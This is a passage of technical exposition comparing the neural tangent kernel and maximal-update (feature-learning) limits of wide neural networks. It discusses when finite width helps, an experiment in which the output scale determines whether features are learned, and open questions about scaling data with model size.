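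Roberts, Yaida and Hanin argue that finite width supplies representation learning, which is a benefit under NTK scaling at fixed depth. But a network can also learn representations at infinite width if its output is scaled differently, so this benefit does not refute the hypothesis. The two positions concern different scalings, and both can be correct.

Other apparent benefits of finite width may also be achievable without it. In the Bayesian linear networks of the last section, a finite network sometimes outperformed the infinite one because fitting the data corrected the scale of its predictions. Choosing a better initial weight variance would do the same at infinite width. The result with noisy labels is a more interesting challenge, but it comes from one data set, and stopping training earlier or adding regularisation might help the wider networks just as much. Vyas and colleagues suspect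 that such exceptions occur only when networks see the same data repeatedly.

The disagreement is about which limit better describes the networks people use. A parametrisation is a rule for a whole family of widths, so a single network can fit more than one. If a network of width *n* = 1,000 has output weights of variance 0.001, that variance is 1/*n* under NTK scaling and 1,000/*n*² under maximal-update scaling. Either limit can serve as a starting point, and the better one needs smaller corrections.

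Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from Chizat and others in which a network with 200 hidden ReLU neurons learns to imitate one with three. The larger network's output is an average over its neurons, multiplied by a constant α. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and gather around the directions of the three target neurons. With α = 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. NTK scaling at this width corresponds to α of about 14. Since both runs use the same width, the output scale alone determines which limit is closer.

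The evidence favours a feature-learning limit for image classifiers. Changes in the kernel account for much of their accuracy, and networks of practical width agree closely with one another under maximal-update scaling. A theory that starts from the frozen kernel has to explain the effect of these changes through corrections that it assumes are small.

The frozen kernel and its first corrections have explicit solutions. The feature-learning limit generally requires following the kernels numerically throughout training, and its corrections are even harder to compute. Yaida's intermediate scalings are a compromise that allows small, calculable amounts of representation learning without the randomness of finite width, but no one seems to have tested whether they describe practical networks well.

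Both starting points usually hold the amount of data fixed while the width grows, whereas practitioners train larger models on more data. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results do not cover limits in which training time grows with width. Simon and colleagues think that explaining how loss falls with model size will probably require taking data and parameters to infinity together, because an infinite model can fit every example in a fixed data set.
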